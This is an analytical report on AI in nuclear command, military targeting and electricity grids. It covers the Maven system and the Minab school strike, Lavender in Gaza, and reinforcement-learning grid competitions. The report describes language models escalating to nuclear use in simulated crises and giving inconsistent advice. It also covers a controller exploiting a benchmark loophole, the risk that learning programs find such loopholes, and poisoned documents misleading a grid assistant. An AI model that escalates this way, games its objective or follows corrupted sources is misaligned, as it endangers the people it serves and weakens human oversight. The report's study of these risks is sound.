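| Assessment | In use, according to NORAD: a program that combines data from over 300 sensors | Inferred: AI that sorts sensor data for commanders |
| Advice | Official aim: AI that speeds up human decisions | Academic proposal: AI that gives leaders more credible information |
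| Decision | Official policy: a human in the loop | Official statement: human control |
| Transmission | Under way: AI for NC3 cybersecurity | Little official information |

Missile-warning software identifies a launch and its trajectory, and people then validate the result. Machine learning could help the software reject false tracks, which appear when it joins unrelated signals, such as glints of sunlight, into the path of a missile that doesn't exist. A classifier trained on test launches could compare each track's brightness and movement with those of real missiles and discard poor matches. A Chinese academic cited by Saalman suggested in 2022 that AI could make early warning more reliable and misjudgement less likely. But the classifier might also discard a real track, and it would have no actual nuclear attack to learn from. Mishra and Reiner write that planners of nuclear systems have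 historically preferred software whose reasoning they can follow and verify.

NORAD's Pathfinder program combines data from military, commercial and government sensors that used to sit in separate systems. According to Mishra and Reiner, it lets operators assess threats faster. NORAD also watches for aircraft and cruise missiles, so its use of Pathfinder doesn't show that its ballistic-missile warnings depend on the program. Combining data can expose a faulty sensor, because the other sensors will disagree with it, but it also puts one program between many sensors and the officer. NORAD's officers dismissed the false warnings of 1979 and 1980 by comparing the processed display with direct sensor data. They would lose that check if a combined picture ever replaced the direct data.

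The clearest official statement about using AI for advice describes an aim, not current use. Hays reports that General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, told Congress in March 2025 that the command would use AI to "enable and accelerate human decision-making". Cotton also said a gap remained to be bridged before nuclear systems could adopt AI. US national laboratories already use OpenAI's models, but Saalman lists this under managing and securing the weapons stockpile, which is very different from advising a president during an attack.

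The US defence act for fiscal year 2025 states a policy that AI should not compromise the validation of nuclear orders or the requirement that people act to carry them out. The best-known attempt to automate this final stage of the command chain is Perimeter, a Soviet system inherited by Russia that could transmit launch orders if an attack killed the leadership. By most accounts it still needed officers in a bunker to act, and it long predates modern AI.

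India's official sources mostly discuss AI in civil nuclear plants or only in theory, although Saalman found signs that Indian manufacturers use it to produce nuclear-capable missiles. A fault there could make a missile unreliable, but it wouldn't cause a false warning of an attack.

In June 2026, Scharre and Depp judged in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* that the US defence department's integration of AI into nuclear systems was "clearly taking a back seat" to its use in planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work. This is evidence against the idea that the most critical positions always get new technology first. It is weaker evidence that the nuclear risk is low, because even a low-priority project could put an influential tool in a warning centre.

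### Why most alarms would be false

Even an accurate warning system can produce mostly false alarms, because nuclear attacks are so rare. As an illustration, suppose that the chance of an attack is 1 in a million on any day, that the system detects 99% of attacks, and that it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of raising a false alarm each day. The chance that an alarm is real is then:

(0.000001 × 0.99) ÷ (0.000001 × 0.99 + 0.999999 × 0.001) ≈ 0.1%

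In a million days, there would be about 1,000 false alarms and one real one. If AI cut false alarms a hundredfold without missing any more attacks, there would be about 10 false alarms for each real one. The chance that an alarm is real would rise from about 0.1% to about 9%, but an officer who believed every alarm would still usually be wrong.

The benefit also depends on how officers respond to the better system. Suppose that they originally believed 1 in 1,000 false alarms:

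| System | False alarms per million days | Share that officers believe | False alarms believed per million days |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 1,000 | 0.1% | 1 |
| Improved, same trust | 10 | 0.1% | 0.01 |
| Improved, more trust | 10 | 10% | 1 |
| Improved, much more trust | 10 | 50% | 5 |

Some extra trust is reasonable, since an alarm from the improved system is about 91 times as likely to be real. But if officers became 91 times as likely to believe each false alarm, they would believe only 9% fewer false alarms in total.

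Crews could come to trust a warning system more because its false alarms are rare. The original system gives a false alarm about once every three years, so most crews would have some experience of dismissing one. The improved system gives one about every 270 years, so hardly any officer would ever see one. Exercises could replace some of that experience, provided crews didn't know which alarms were drills.

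In a crisis, officers could no longer dismiss an alarm just because attacks are rare. If the chance of an attack rose to 1 in 10,000 a day, an alarm from the improved system would be about 91% likely to be real, compared with 9% for one from the original.

Confirming the improved false-alarm rate from experience would take roughly 820 years without a false alarm, so operators would have to rely on simulations and test launches, which may not include whatever causes the next false alarm. Fewer false alarms are still well worth having, but officers will have less reason to doubt the system as it improves, which strengthens the case for keeping direct sensor data.

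### AI outside nuclear forces

According to other SIPRI research, AI can raise nuclear risk even when it isn't used in NC3. For example, if AI helps one side find targets and plan conventional strikes within minutes, the other side may fear losing its nuclear forces before it can use them. Its leaders would then have a reason to act sooner, with less time to check what they have been told.

AI can also bias the advice leaders receive. An intelligence tool that has learned to favour worst-case interpretations might describe a routine exercise as preparation for an attack. The president would still make any nuclear decision, but would base it on a mistaken report from outside the nuclear chain of command.

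Weapons that can carry nuclear or conventional warheads, such as China's DF-26 missile, connect conventional and nuclear forces more directly. An AI tool that selected DF-26 launchers as conventional targets could lead its users to destroy nuclear weapons by mistake, and China might take this for the start of a nuclear attack. Saalman points out that the United States requires "human control" over nuclear decisions but only "human judgement" over conventional force, which complicates the rules for such weapons.

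These mechanisms are plausible, but no crisis has yet tested them. Better information could also calm a crisis. A 2018 report from Tsinghua University, which Saalman summarises, argued that where nuclear-armed states distrust each other, more efficient reconnaissance could give their leaders more credible information. Whether AI calms or worsens a crisis probably depends on whether leaders use the time it saves to check the information or to act on it.

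According to Scharre and Depp, the Pentagon has used such AI tools to support intelligence analysis and planning for operations in Iran. Iran has no nuclear weapons, so this is weak evidence about nuclear escalation. But if SIPRI's argument is right, a register of AI systems inside NC3 would miss some of the deployments that matter. The risk would also depend on how widely the armed forces adopt AI, because each additional planning or intelligence tool could produce a mistaken report.

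### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union. The models played 21 games totaling 329 turns. Each turn, both sides moved simultaneously. Each model assessed the situation, forecast its opponent's next move, and chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

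At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, and 76% reached threats of strategic nuclear attack. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it deliberately once. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose a lower step and the simulation randomly escalated it, a feature Payne included to represent accidents and miscommunication. No model made a concession, although eight of the options were concessions.

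The rules probably explain part of this. The side that escalated further gained territory in proportion to the difference, and a large enough lead won the game. Nuclear combat damaged both sides' forces, but the game ended in mutual destruction only if both chose all-out war in the same turn. These rules gave a model good reason to escalate. A real leader who could lose several cities would face very different incentives.

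Payne acknowledges that 21 games are too few for robust statistical confidence in all the findings, and that nobody proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions. Newer models have since replaced all three that played. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) points out that the games were only in English. In its own tests, as summarised in a later study, some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese.

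That later study, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), had less alarming results. It gave eight models 151 scenarios written by experts in international relations, varying the wording and the country the model was advising. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, every model chose nuclear use in less than 2% of its answers. Nuclear threats were much more common, at 8% to 22% depending on the model.

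The two studies' results differ partly because Payne counted games in which anyone used a nuclear weapon at any point, while Jensen and colleagues counted single answers. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, with two players choosing each turn. If each choice had an independent 2% chance of being nuclear use, about 47% of games would include it. That is half the rate Payne found, so the rules, the models or the pressure of a continuing conflict must account for the rest of the gap.

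When a model only gives advice, the inconsistency of its answers may matter more than their aggressiveness. Jensen and colleagues put every question to each model five times, and all five answers agreed on only 43% of the escalation questions. On 24% of them, the same model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. A planner who asked only once would see a single recommendation with a tidy rationale, and would not see that the model might answer differently if asked again.

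Time pressure may also change a model's behaviour. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. The deadline games used different scenarios, so Payne cannot fully separate the effects of the deadline and the scenario. But real missile warnings always come with a deadline, and a model that seemed restrained in tests without one might not stay restrained with ten minutes left.

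These studies are weak evidence of how likely a real deployment is to start a nuclear war. They tested general-purpose models without the documents, restrictions and human colleagues that a real adviser would have, and Jensen and colleagues had no human answers for comparison. The studies do give a military buyer strong reasons to test the exact system it plans to use, repeatedly and under time pressure.

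### Pledges of human control

According to Jensen and colleagues, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all but North Korea and Israel, have promised in varying terms to leave any decision about nuclear use to people. Some of these commitments are vague, and Saalman describes Indian officials as reluctant to discuss nuclear uses of AI at all.

The best-known pledge came in November 2024, when presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Financial reported that China's official summary echoed the White House's wording. According to The Star's *Biden, Xi agree they won’t give AI control over nuclear weapons* (2024), Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, told reporters that neither country had been about to hand that decision to AI, and called the principle "a good place to start".

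The 2024 statement covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. It would allow AI to detect an attack, judge that it was real and recommend a response, as long as a person made the final choice. US policy is broader. Cotton promised in testimony that a human would be in the loop for all actions critical to informing and executing the president's decision. But an officer with 30 seconds and a single AI-generated display would still count as a human in the loop. China's position has become less specific. A Chinese white paper from November 2025 calls for human control over "relevant weapon systems" and, as Saalman notes, no longer refers explicitly to nuclear ones.

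Xi and President Donald Trump discussed military AI in Shenzhen in November 2026. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions" (Reuters, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The agreement is broader than the 2024 statement because it includes conventional force, where SIPRI's researchers see much of the danger. However, Bessent did not define "involved" or "major", and neither government has explained how the agreement will work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

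The pledges are firmest about the launch decision, which no government is known to be planning to automate. They contain much less about the warnings and advice that AI is more likely to influence. States could extend the pledges by promising that officers will always have sensor data that no AI system has processed. Rivals could not easily verify this, but each state would have its own reason to keep the promise, because a false warning also endangers the country that believes it.

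## AI in military targeting

AI has far more influence over conventional strikes than over nuclear weapons. In the Newsweek analysis *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, O'Connor (2026) reports that the United States and Israel struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 Iran war with the help of the Maven Smart System, which the data-analysis company Palantir built for the US military. One of that day's strikes hit a primary school.

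### From intelligence to strike

Planners call the sequence that leads to a strike the "kill chain". The details differ between armed forces, but most follow steps like these:

| Step | What people decide | How software can help |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Finding | Which sites might be targets | Detects objects in images and combines them with other intelligence |
| Vetting | Whether a site really is a lawful military target | Compares new intelligence with the existing file |
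| Planning | Which weapon to use, and how many civilians might die | Matches weapons to targets and estimates civilian harm |
| Approval | Whether to strike | Puts the whole plan in front of a commander |
| Assessment | What the strike actually hit | Compares images from before and after |

A mistake in finding or vetting a target is hard to catch later because everyone works from the same description. If the file wrongly lists a building as a naval barracks, a planner will choose a weapon suited to a barracks and expect few civilians inside.

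Maven is used across much of this chain. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that US officials relied on it to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons. Planners can assemble a strike by clicking and dragging in a single program, which cuts hours or days of work to minutes, according to Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command (Centcom), which runs US operations in the Middle East, has stressed that people make the final decisions (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Maven is therefore formally an advisory tool, but its actual influence on those decisions depends on how thoroughly people check its recommendations.

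### Maven from 2017 to the Iran war

The US defence department started Project Maven in 2017 to find objects in drone video, which was arriving faster than analysts could watch it. Google worked on the project but decided not to renew its contract after employees protested in 2018. Palantir's later system combined image recognition with many other kinds of intelligence. In February 2024, Maven's algorithms helped US Central Command narrow down targets for more than 85 strikes in Iraq and Syria.

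Maven recognised objects with about 60% accuracy, compared with 84% for human analysts, and its accuracy fell below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility, according to an Air Force Times account of Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024. Its main advantage was speed. Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology reported in 2024 that an Army unit using Maven had needed only about 20 people to roughly match the targeting work of a 2003 Iraq war cell of more than 2,000.

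In March 2026 the Pentagon made Maven a "program of record", which is meant to secure long-term funding. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026) reports that the system supported almost all of 13,500 US strikes in Iran. O'Connor gives 13,000 targets after one month, or about 430 a day. The first day's rate was more than twice as high, at about one target every 86 seconds. The 86-second figure doesn't measure how long anyone had to review a target, because many people worked in parallel and some of the preparation came before the war.

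Maven also gave its users access to Claude, a large language model made by Anthropic. The Decoder writes that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, while The New York Times (2026) reported that it helps to identify points of interest for intelligence officers but does not directly create targets. These accounts may differ less than they seem to, since a point of interest can become a target within minutes if nobody looks at it closely.

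### The strike on the Minab school

On the morning of 28 February 2026, two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh school in Minab, in southern Iran. The most detailed findings come from a September 2026 Bloomberg investigation, which drew on officials involved in an internal Pentagon review. According to *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026), these officials described a cascade of preventable failures that included overreliance on AI. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarises Bloomberg's findings at length, but it appeared in a newsletter openly hostile to the Trump administration.

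The school stood on land that had been part of a military compound, and US databases still listed the site as military. Satellite images suggest that by 2017 new walls and separate entrances had cut the school off from the base. By 2018 a football pitch and playground markings were visible. An analyst noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system that wasn't connected to the main intelligence database, so the correction never reached the people choosing targets.

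Specialists in preventing civilian harm might have caught the error, but none reviewed the site. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had ordered cuts that shrank their units by about 90% across the department. Centcom's team went from ten people to one. ProPublica adds that Centcom refilled "a handful" of those posts to help with the Iran campaign.

Maven then recommended the school as one of the sites to attack on the first day, according to Bloomberg reporting summarised in EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Staff had minutes to do work on target lists that had taken hours in earlier conflicts. Erfan writes that some Centcom personnel expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence about the site, but it did not.

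Palantir told Bloomberg that it was "not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. It later gave Maven a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies people have missed. Erfan treats this function as a fix for the gap that contributed to the strike. Its addition suggests that such a check was feasible, but companies often add safeguards after accidents they did not cause. A more troubling possibility is that Centcom's staff and Palantir each thought the other was checking the data.

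Reports of the strike's death toll vary. O'Connor gives 156 dead, including 120 children. A UN fact-finding mission counted 157, including 123 children, while a separate UN communication cited information that at least 168 people had died. Iranian state media reported that at least 168 children had died, according to Lyngaas at CNN. Gizmodo's *Outdated Targeting Data Blamed for Strike on Iranian School* gives at least 175 dead. The UN mission also found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. Bloomberg reported that the people involved thought they were attacking a military site, which would make the strike an accident.

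The Pentagon had still not published its findings in late November 2026, according to O'Connor. Lawmakers said the investigating officer had submitted a first version in April and Centcom had held it since, Egypt Independent reported. Bloomberg reported in October that senior officials planned to wait until after the midterm elections on 3 November to release the report.

### AI error, human error or bad data

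No public evidence so far shows that Maven misread an image or invented a target. It recommended a site that the database already listed as military, so its poor accuracy at recognising objects probably had little to do with the strike. If AI failed at Minab, it failed by not flagging the target as doubtful, and it is unclear whether it was designed to do so. Staff who expected a warning could still have taken the absence of one as a sign that the target was valid, which is a form of automation bias.

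In March, officials told The New York Times that new technology was probably not the cause and blamed a human error common in wartime. Semafor's sources also blamed people. Semafor reported that reviewers with outdated information had little reason to doubt the target unless they compared new satellite photos with old ones.

The 1999 bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade is a strong precedent for blaming targeting errors on bad data. US aircraft struck the embassy, killing three people, because the CIA had located a Yugoslav military office in the wrong building. The agency's director, George Tenet, told Congress that databases had not been updated after the embassy moved and that one officer's doubts about the target had failed to stop the strike. These failures caused the disaster without modern AI, and this was the only target the CIA proposed in the whole campaign.

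But people could have caught the error in the data at Minab. An analyst had spotted the school seven years earlier, and anyone who looked at a recent image had a good chance of doing the same, but too few people looked. Steven Feldstein, a former US official now at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told O'Connor that operators have an "exceedingly small" window to review targets. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, said such harm often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged, and that AI could speed up this kind of error.

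The best explanation therefore seems to be human error at machine speed, starting with bad data. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) similarly argues that AI amplified existing failures but did not necessarily create the faulty intelligence. Maven's contribution is much less certain. Hegseth could have cut the civilian-harm teams without it, and commanders could have demanded a rushed list from human analysts, though probably a shorter one.

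The Pentagon could get a better idea of how well the vetting worked by rechecking the other targets from the first day. If reviewers caught many other stale entries, Minab was a rare lapse in a process that mostly worked. If they caught hardly any, the vetting was close to a formality. It would also help to know how often staff caught such errors in earlier, slower campaigns.

David Petraeus, a retired general who once led Centcom, said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision at Minab. He is probably right, and Bloomberg also described Maven as informing a human decision, but neither account establishes how much influence Maven had.

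### Israel's Lavender and Gospel systems

Accounts conflict over how much people checked the targets that AI systems recommended in Gaza. The Israeli army's Gospel system recommends buildings and other structures as targets. Its Lavender system rated nearly everyone in Gaza on how likely they were to be a militant, according to the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham. Six Israeli intelligence officers told Abraham, for an April 2024 article in +972 Magazine, that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants early in the war. They also said the army knew from a sample that about 10% of Lavender's identifications were wrong. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target, mostly to confirm that the target was a man.

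At that pace, one person could review all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or five working weeks. If the 10% error rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake. This isn't an estimate of wrongful deaths, since Israel did not attack everyone on the list.

The Israeli military rejected Abraham's account. It said that it does not use AI to identify militants or predict whether someone is one, that Lavender is simply a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that analysts must examine each target independently. It has been more open about the Gospel, which it said in November 2023 helped produce targets quickly. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of the Israeli military, said that a targeting system produced 100 targets a day in the 2021 Gaza war, whereas the army had previously produced about 50 a year there.

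The military's broad denial about Lavender is hard to reconcile with a 2023 talk that The Guardian later reported. In it, an officer from Israel's signals intelligence unit described using machine learning to find unknown members of a militant group from those already known. But the talk doesn't confirm the 20-second reviews or the error rate, which come from anonymous testimony. Army rules may also have required independent checks that some officers skipped. Logs showing how long analysts spent on each name and how many they rejected would be much better evidence than the testimony or the denial.

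### Counting decisions as well as positions

Maven and Lavender differ from a missile-warning program, which may face one decisive alarm in decades. A targeting system influences thousands of decisions, any of which can kill people. Its risk depends on its decision volume, the number of consequential decisions it handles, as well as on its position and authority:

expected mistakes = decisions × chance of a mistake in each

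Suppose, with an invented figure, that 1 in 10,000 strikes hits a crowded civilian building because of a mistake that nobody catches. If the mistakes are independent, the risk grows with the number of strikes:

| Strikes | Expected mistakes of this kind | Chance of at least one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 0.01 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 10% |
| 13,000 | 1.3 | 73% |

In practice the mistakes may not be independent. If the software never checks the age of database entries, it can make the same mistake for every target with an outdated entry.

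Greater volume can also outweigh greater accuracy. If AI halves the chance of a mistake but leads a force to strike ten times as many targets, the force will make five times as many mistakes. If AI only speeds up strikes that would have happened anyway, the force will make half as many. The Iran war doesn't clearly fit either case. By July, Cooper had told the Pentagon and the White House that the target list was mostly exhausted, according to Axios's sources. The number of targets was evidently limited, but a slower force might never have reached that limit.

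The number of users is a misleading measure of this risk. When 20 people do the work of 2,000, each of them handles 100 times as many decisions. Maven had more than 20,000 users by May 2025, so it is no longer a tiny deployment, but that is still a negligible share of all AI users. The targeting record therefore supports the claim that a few deployments can do far more harm than their number of users suggests. It is harder to say whether they can cause a catastrophic accident.

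### From separate strikes to a catastrophe

Killing a million people would take about 6,250 mistakes like the one at Minab, which killed about 160. That is nearly half the number of targets struck in the first month of the war. Even a very careless campaign would be unlikely to reach the higher thresholds for a catastrophe through separate accidents.

Smaller populations can suffer harm on a national scale from far fewer mistakes than larger ones. If Lavender wrongly marked 3,700 people, that was almost 0.2% of Gaza's population, equivalent to about 600,000 people in the United States. Attacks on most of them could reasonably count as a national catastrophe. But much of the harm in such a campaign would not be accidental. Civilian deaths that commanders foresee and accept when they approve a strike result from policy, even if software chose the target.

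A single mistaken strike could also cause a catastrophe by widening a war. The known cases are fairly reassuring, but there are only a few, and none involved a mistaken attack on a rival's nuclear forces. After the Belgrade bombing, crowds attacked US diplomatic buildings in China and the Chinese government suspended military talks, but the two countries did not fight. The *Vincennes* shootdown did not lead to a wider war either. The Minab strike could not have started the Iran war, which had already begun that day.

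The number of decisions matters here too. If, hypothetically, 1 strike in 100,000 hit something that drew another major power into a war, a campaign of 13,000 strikes would have about a 12% chance of doing so. The real rate would depend heavily on where the war was. For example, such a mistake would be far more likely in a campaign near Chinese missile bases than in one in a country without nuclear weapons.

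## Machine learning in electricity grids and the risk of cascading blackouts

An electricity grid can fail across a whole country without a war or a decision by any leader. On 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost power in about 90 seconds. AI did not cause that blackout, and most machine learning in grids today only makes forecasts or gives advice. The harm an error in this software could cause depends on how engineers keep a grid stable and how often their safeguards fail together.

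### How a grid stays stable

Power plants have to produce as much electricity as customers use at every moment, because most grids can store only a little. Generators across the grid turn in step, at 50 cycles a second in Europe and 60 in North America. If demand exceeds supply, they slow down and this frequency falls. Plants automatically raise their output within seconds, and operators then call on reserves, which are plants with output to spare. If the frequency keeps falling, automatic devices cut off some customers to keep the power on for the rest.

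Operators also have to keep the voltage within a safe range throughout the grid. They do this largely with reactive power, energy that flows back and forth without doing useful work. Equipment that supplies reactive power raises the voltage nearby, and equipment that absorbs it lowers the voltage.

Each power line can carry only so much electricity before it overheats and sags. *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai, 2025) explains that operators cannot direct power from a chosen plant to a chosen customer. If a line disconnects, its power shifts at once to the remaining lines and may overload them. If this repeats often enough, it becomes a cascading failure.

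Operators therefore run the grid so that it can survive the loss of any one component, a rule known as N-1. After a loss, they rearrange the grid, usually within about 30 minutes, so that it can survive another, but they can do this only if they know about the first loss.

Protection relays act much faster than control room operators. A relay measures conditions on one line or machine and, without operator action, disconnects it within a fraction of a second if they cross a set limit. Operators watch alarms, measurements that refresh every few seconds, and simulations of what would happen if each component failed.

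### Where machine learning is in use

| Use | Status | Authority | What an error could do |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Forecasting demand, wind, solar and batteries | In use | Informs how much reserve operators hold | Leave too little reserve |
| Reviewing planned outages | In use in California | Advises reviewers | Take out a line at a bad time |
| State estimation, which turns imperfect measurements into one picture of the grid | Mostly research | Shapes what operators see | Mislead every later step |
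| Faster power-flow calculation | Possible future use in Texas | Selects the dangers operators look at | Miss a dangerous failure |
| Handling alarms and advising on switching | Prototypes and competitions | Recommends actions | Hide a fault or overload a line |
| Closed-loop control | Research | Acts by itself | Disconnect equipment before anyone can respond |

Forecasting is the most established use. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), a review by the operator of most of the Texas grid, describes two tools already in use that predict how much charge batteries hold and how much power certain large customers will use, up to a week ahead. A tool for finding errors in market prices was still in development. ERCOT listed faster power-flow calculation only as a potential use. Its current method is so slow that staff must limit how many situations they study in real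 time, so a faster model could reveal dangers they now have no time to look for.

The California grid operator, CAISO, has gone further with language models. Its *2025 Year in Review* describes a pilot that helps staff manage requests to take equipment out of service for maintenance. *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations* (Khuhro, 2026), written by an executive at the company that built the system, reports that it was in daily use by 2026. The system's agents check more than 500 requests in under eight minutes each night, and human reviewers make the final decisions.

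Khuhro puts the reviewers' workload at about 40 analyst hours a day for roughly 700 new requests, or about three and a half minutes each. If reviewers trust the agents' reports enough to spend only a few seconds on each request, the agents will effectively make most of the decisions. A wrongly approved outage could leave the grid unable to survive the next failure, though it would not cause a blackout by itself.

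Tools for the control room are less mature. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), an industry research body, has a prototype that lets operators ask questions about alarms in plain English. *View from the TOP Webinar Series 2026* (EPRI, 2026) lists "basic suggested actions" among the prototype's latest features. EPRI says the design eliminates hallucinations (invented output). Even if it does, an accurate summary can still omit an important alarm.

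In *SoK*, Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026) describe a scenario in which an assistant recommends an unsafe but plausible switching action, and an operator who is short of time and tired of alarms accepts it. In their scenario an attacker has corrupted the assistant's source documents, but an outdated manual could produce the same advice by accident.

None of these operators reports letting a trained model control its transmission grid, although vendors may build models into equipment without the operators reporting them. Aftab Khan, chief strategy officer of PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 US states, wrote in October 2026 that "we're not talking about autonomous operation of the grid" (Khan (2026), in *First GridAdvance Summit Explores Applying AI to the RTO*). PJM uses AI to check applications from new power plants, where a mistake can waste time and money but cannot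 disconnect a transmission line.

Public statements may still omit some uses of AI. *Securing Critical Infrastructure in the Age of AI* (Crichton, Ji and colleagues, 2024) found no explicit examples of generative AI monitoring or controlling physical equipment, but warned that it was hard to assess how deeply sectors used AI. Utilities themselves may not know much more. In *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026), one expert said that most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had read, what it had done and why.

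### Forecast errors and reserves

Suppose a grid's operators expect demand of 30,000 megawatts (MW). They hold 2,000 MW of reserve, half to cover forecast errors and half to cover the loss of the largest power plant, which produces 1,000 MW. The table shows what happens when a trained model predicts too much wind power.

| Reserve | Forecast error | Largest plant | Shortage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
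| 2,000 MW | 800 MW | Running | None |
| 2,000 MW | 800 MW | Fails | None |
| 2,000 MW | 2,600 MW | Running | 600 MW |
| 1,500 MW | 800 MW | Fails | 300 MW |

Reserves can absorb the first error even if the largest plant fails in the same hour, but not an error of 2,600 MW. Operators would then have to cut off about 2% of demand, probably in rotation, and the grid would keep running.

In the last row, a better model has halved the typical forecast error, and the operators have halved the reserve that covers it. This is reasonable on ordinary days. But when the weather is unlike anything in the training data, the new model makes the same 800 MW error as the old one, and the halved reserve is too small to cover it, though the original reserve would have been enough.

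Reserves also have to be in the right place. A plant with 1,000 MW to spare is no use to a city if the lines between them are already full.

### Learning to Run a Power Network

The best-documented research on AI that operates a grid comes from a series of competitions called Learning to Run a Power Network. France's transmission operator, RTE, started them in 2019 to encourage the use of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. *Learning to run a power network challenge for training topology controllers* (2019) describes the first edition, in which programs ran a simulated grid with only 20 lines and 5 generators for several days in five-minute steps. The simulated grid in the 2020 competition had 59 lines and 22 generators, according to *Reinforcement learning for Energies of the future and carbon neutrality* (2022).

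At each step a program can do nothing, switch a line on or off, or rearrange the connections inside a substation so that power takes another route. In later editions it can also adjust power plants and batteries. A line that stays overloaded for too long disconnects, which may overload others, and the run ends if the simulated grid collapses.

On the 2022 scale, a program scores 0 for doing nothing, 80 for surviving every scenario, and up to 100 if it also minimises energy losses and operating costs. The trained programs compared in *Learning Topology Actions for Power Grid Control* (2025) scored between 37 and 42, which is much better than doing nothing but still far from reliable operation.

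*A Rollout-Based Approach to Real-Time Topology and Dispatch Control* (Krame Kadurha, van der Burg and colleagues, 2026) reports a better result from the 2026 competition, which used a 118-node grid. The controller survived 189 of 208 final scenarios and scored 64.39, although a change in the scoring rules makes this hard to compare with earlier results. It had no learned decision rule. It used standard approximations to shortlist actions, simulated each one ten minutes ahead and picked the best. A conventional method that engineers can inspect was therefore competitive with the leading entries, which is a useful check on claims for machine learning.

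The controller failed in the other 19 scenarios, or about 9%. The organisers made the test hard by having a simulated opponent attack lines in each region about once every 32 hours, so this rate is not an estimate of how often the controller would black out a real grid.

Krame Kadurha and colleagues also describe exploiting a loophole in the benchmark's rules. The opponent could not start an attack in a region if any of the lines it might target there was already out of service, so they had their controller keep one disconnected. On a real grid, disconnecting a line doesn't prevent storms or equipment failures, and it usually leaves the grid less able to cope with them. A learning program could find a similar loophole without its designers noticing.

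The simulation also leaves out much of what makes real blackouts dangerous. It calculates the grid's steady state every five minutes, so it cannot show voltage and power swinging from second to second. It normally gives programs correct measurements, and it doesn't model confused operators deciding whether to trust them.

*Centrally Coordinated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Topology Control* (2025) reports that successful entries typically combine expert rules with a trained model and simulate each action before taking it. On a real grid, this check would catch many bad actions. It would not help if the simulation started from incorrect information about the grid, as one operator's did on the day of the 2003 blackout.

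### The North American blackout of 2003

On 14 August 2003 about 50 million people in the north-eastern United States and Ontario lost power. The joint US-Canadian task force that investigated found that the trouble had built up in Ohio over several hours:

1. At 12:15 p.m. a state estimator at the regional grid operator, the Midwest ISO, stopped producing usable results, because it had no information that a line was out. An analyst corrected the problem but forgot to restart the tool's automatic runs. It was not fully working again until 4:04 p.m.
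2. At 1:31 p.m. a power plant near Cleveland shut down, which left the area with less voltage support.
3. At 2:14 p.m. the alarm software at FirstEnergy, the local utility, failed because of a programming error. Its operators did not realise that they had stopped receiving alarms.
4. Between 3:05 and 3:41 p.m. three major lines sagged into trees and disconnected, although none was carrying more than its rated limit. Smaller lines then overloaded and failed.
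5. Just before 4:06 p.m. a relay mistook heavy current and low voltage on another major line for a short circuit, and disconnected it. The failure then spread across the region in about seven minutes.

FirstEnergy's operators had several chances to discover the problem. Neighbouring operators phoned about trouble on the lines, but FirstEnergy's operators doubted the reports because their own alarm system was silent. The company's computer staff restarted the failed servers but did not check with the control room that the alarms worked. The task force concluded that cutting off 1,500 MW of demand around Cleveland and Akron before the last of these lines failed could have prevented the blackout. That is about 2% of the 61,800 MW that the region eventually lost.

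AI did not cause the 2003 Northeast blackout. The alarm software involved followed fixed rules and could not open breakers. But operators relied on it so heavily that when it gave no alarms, they believed the grid was operating normally. One program in one utility's control room helped black out parts of eight states, which supports the claim that where a system is used can matter far more than how many people use it.

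A trained model might have detected that breakers were opening while no alarms arrived, and it could have linked the phone calls to the measurements. A much simpler program that checked whether the alarm system was still running would also have helped. But an AI assistant that summarised the alarm feed would have received no new alarms, and it would have made the problem worse if it had accurately reported this to operators.

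### The Iberian blackout of 2025

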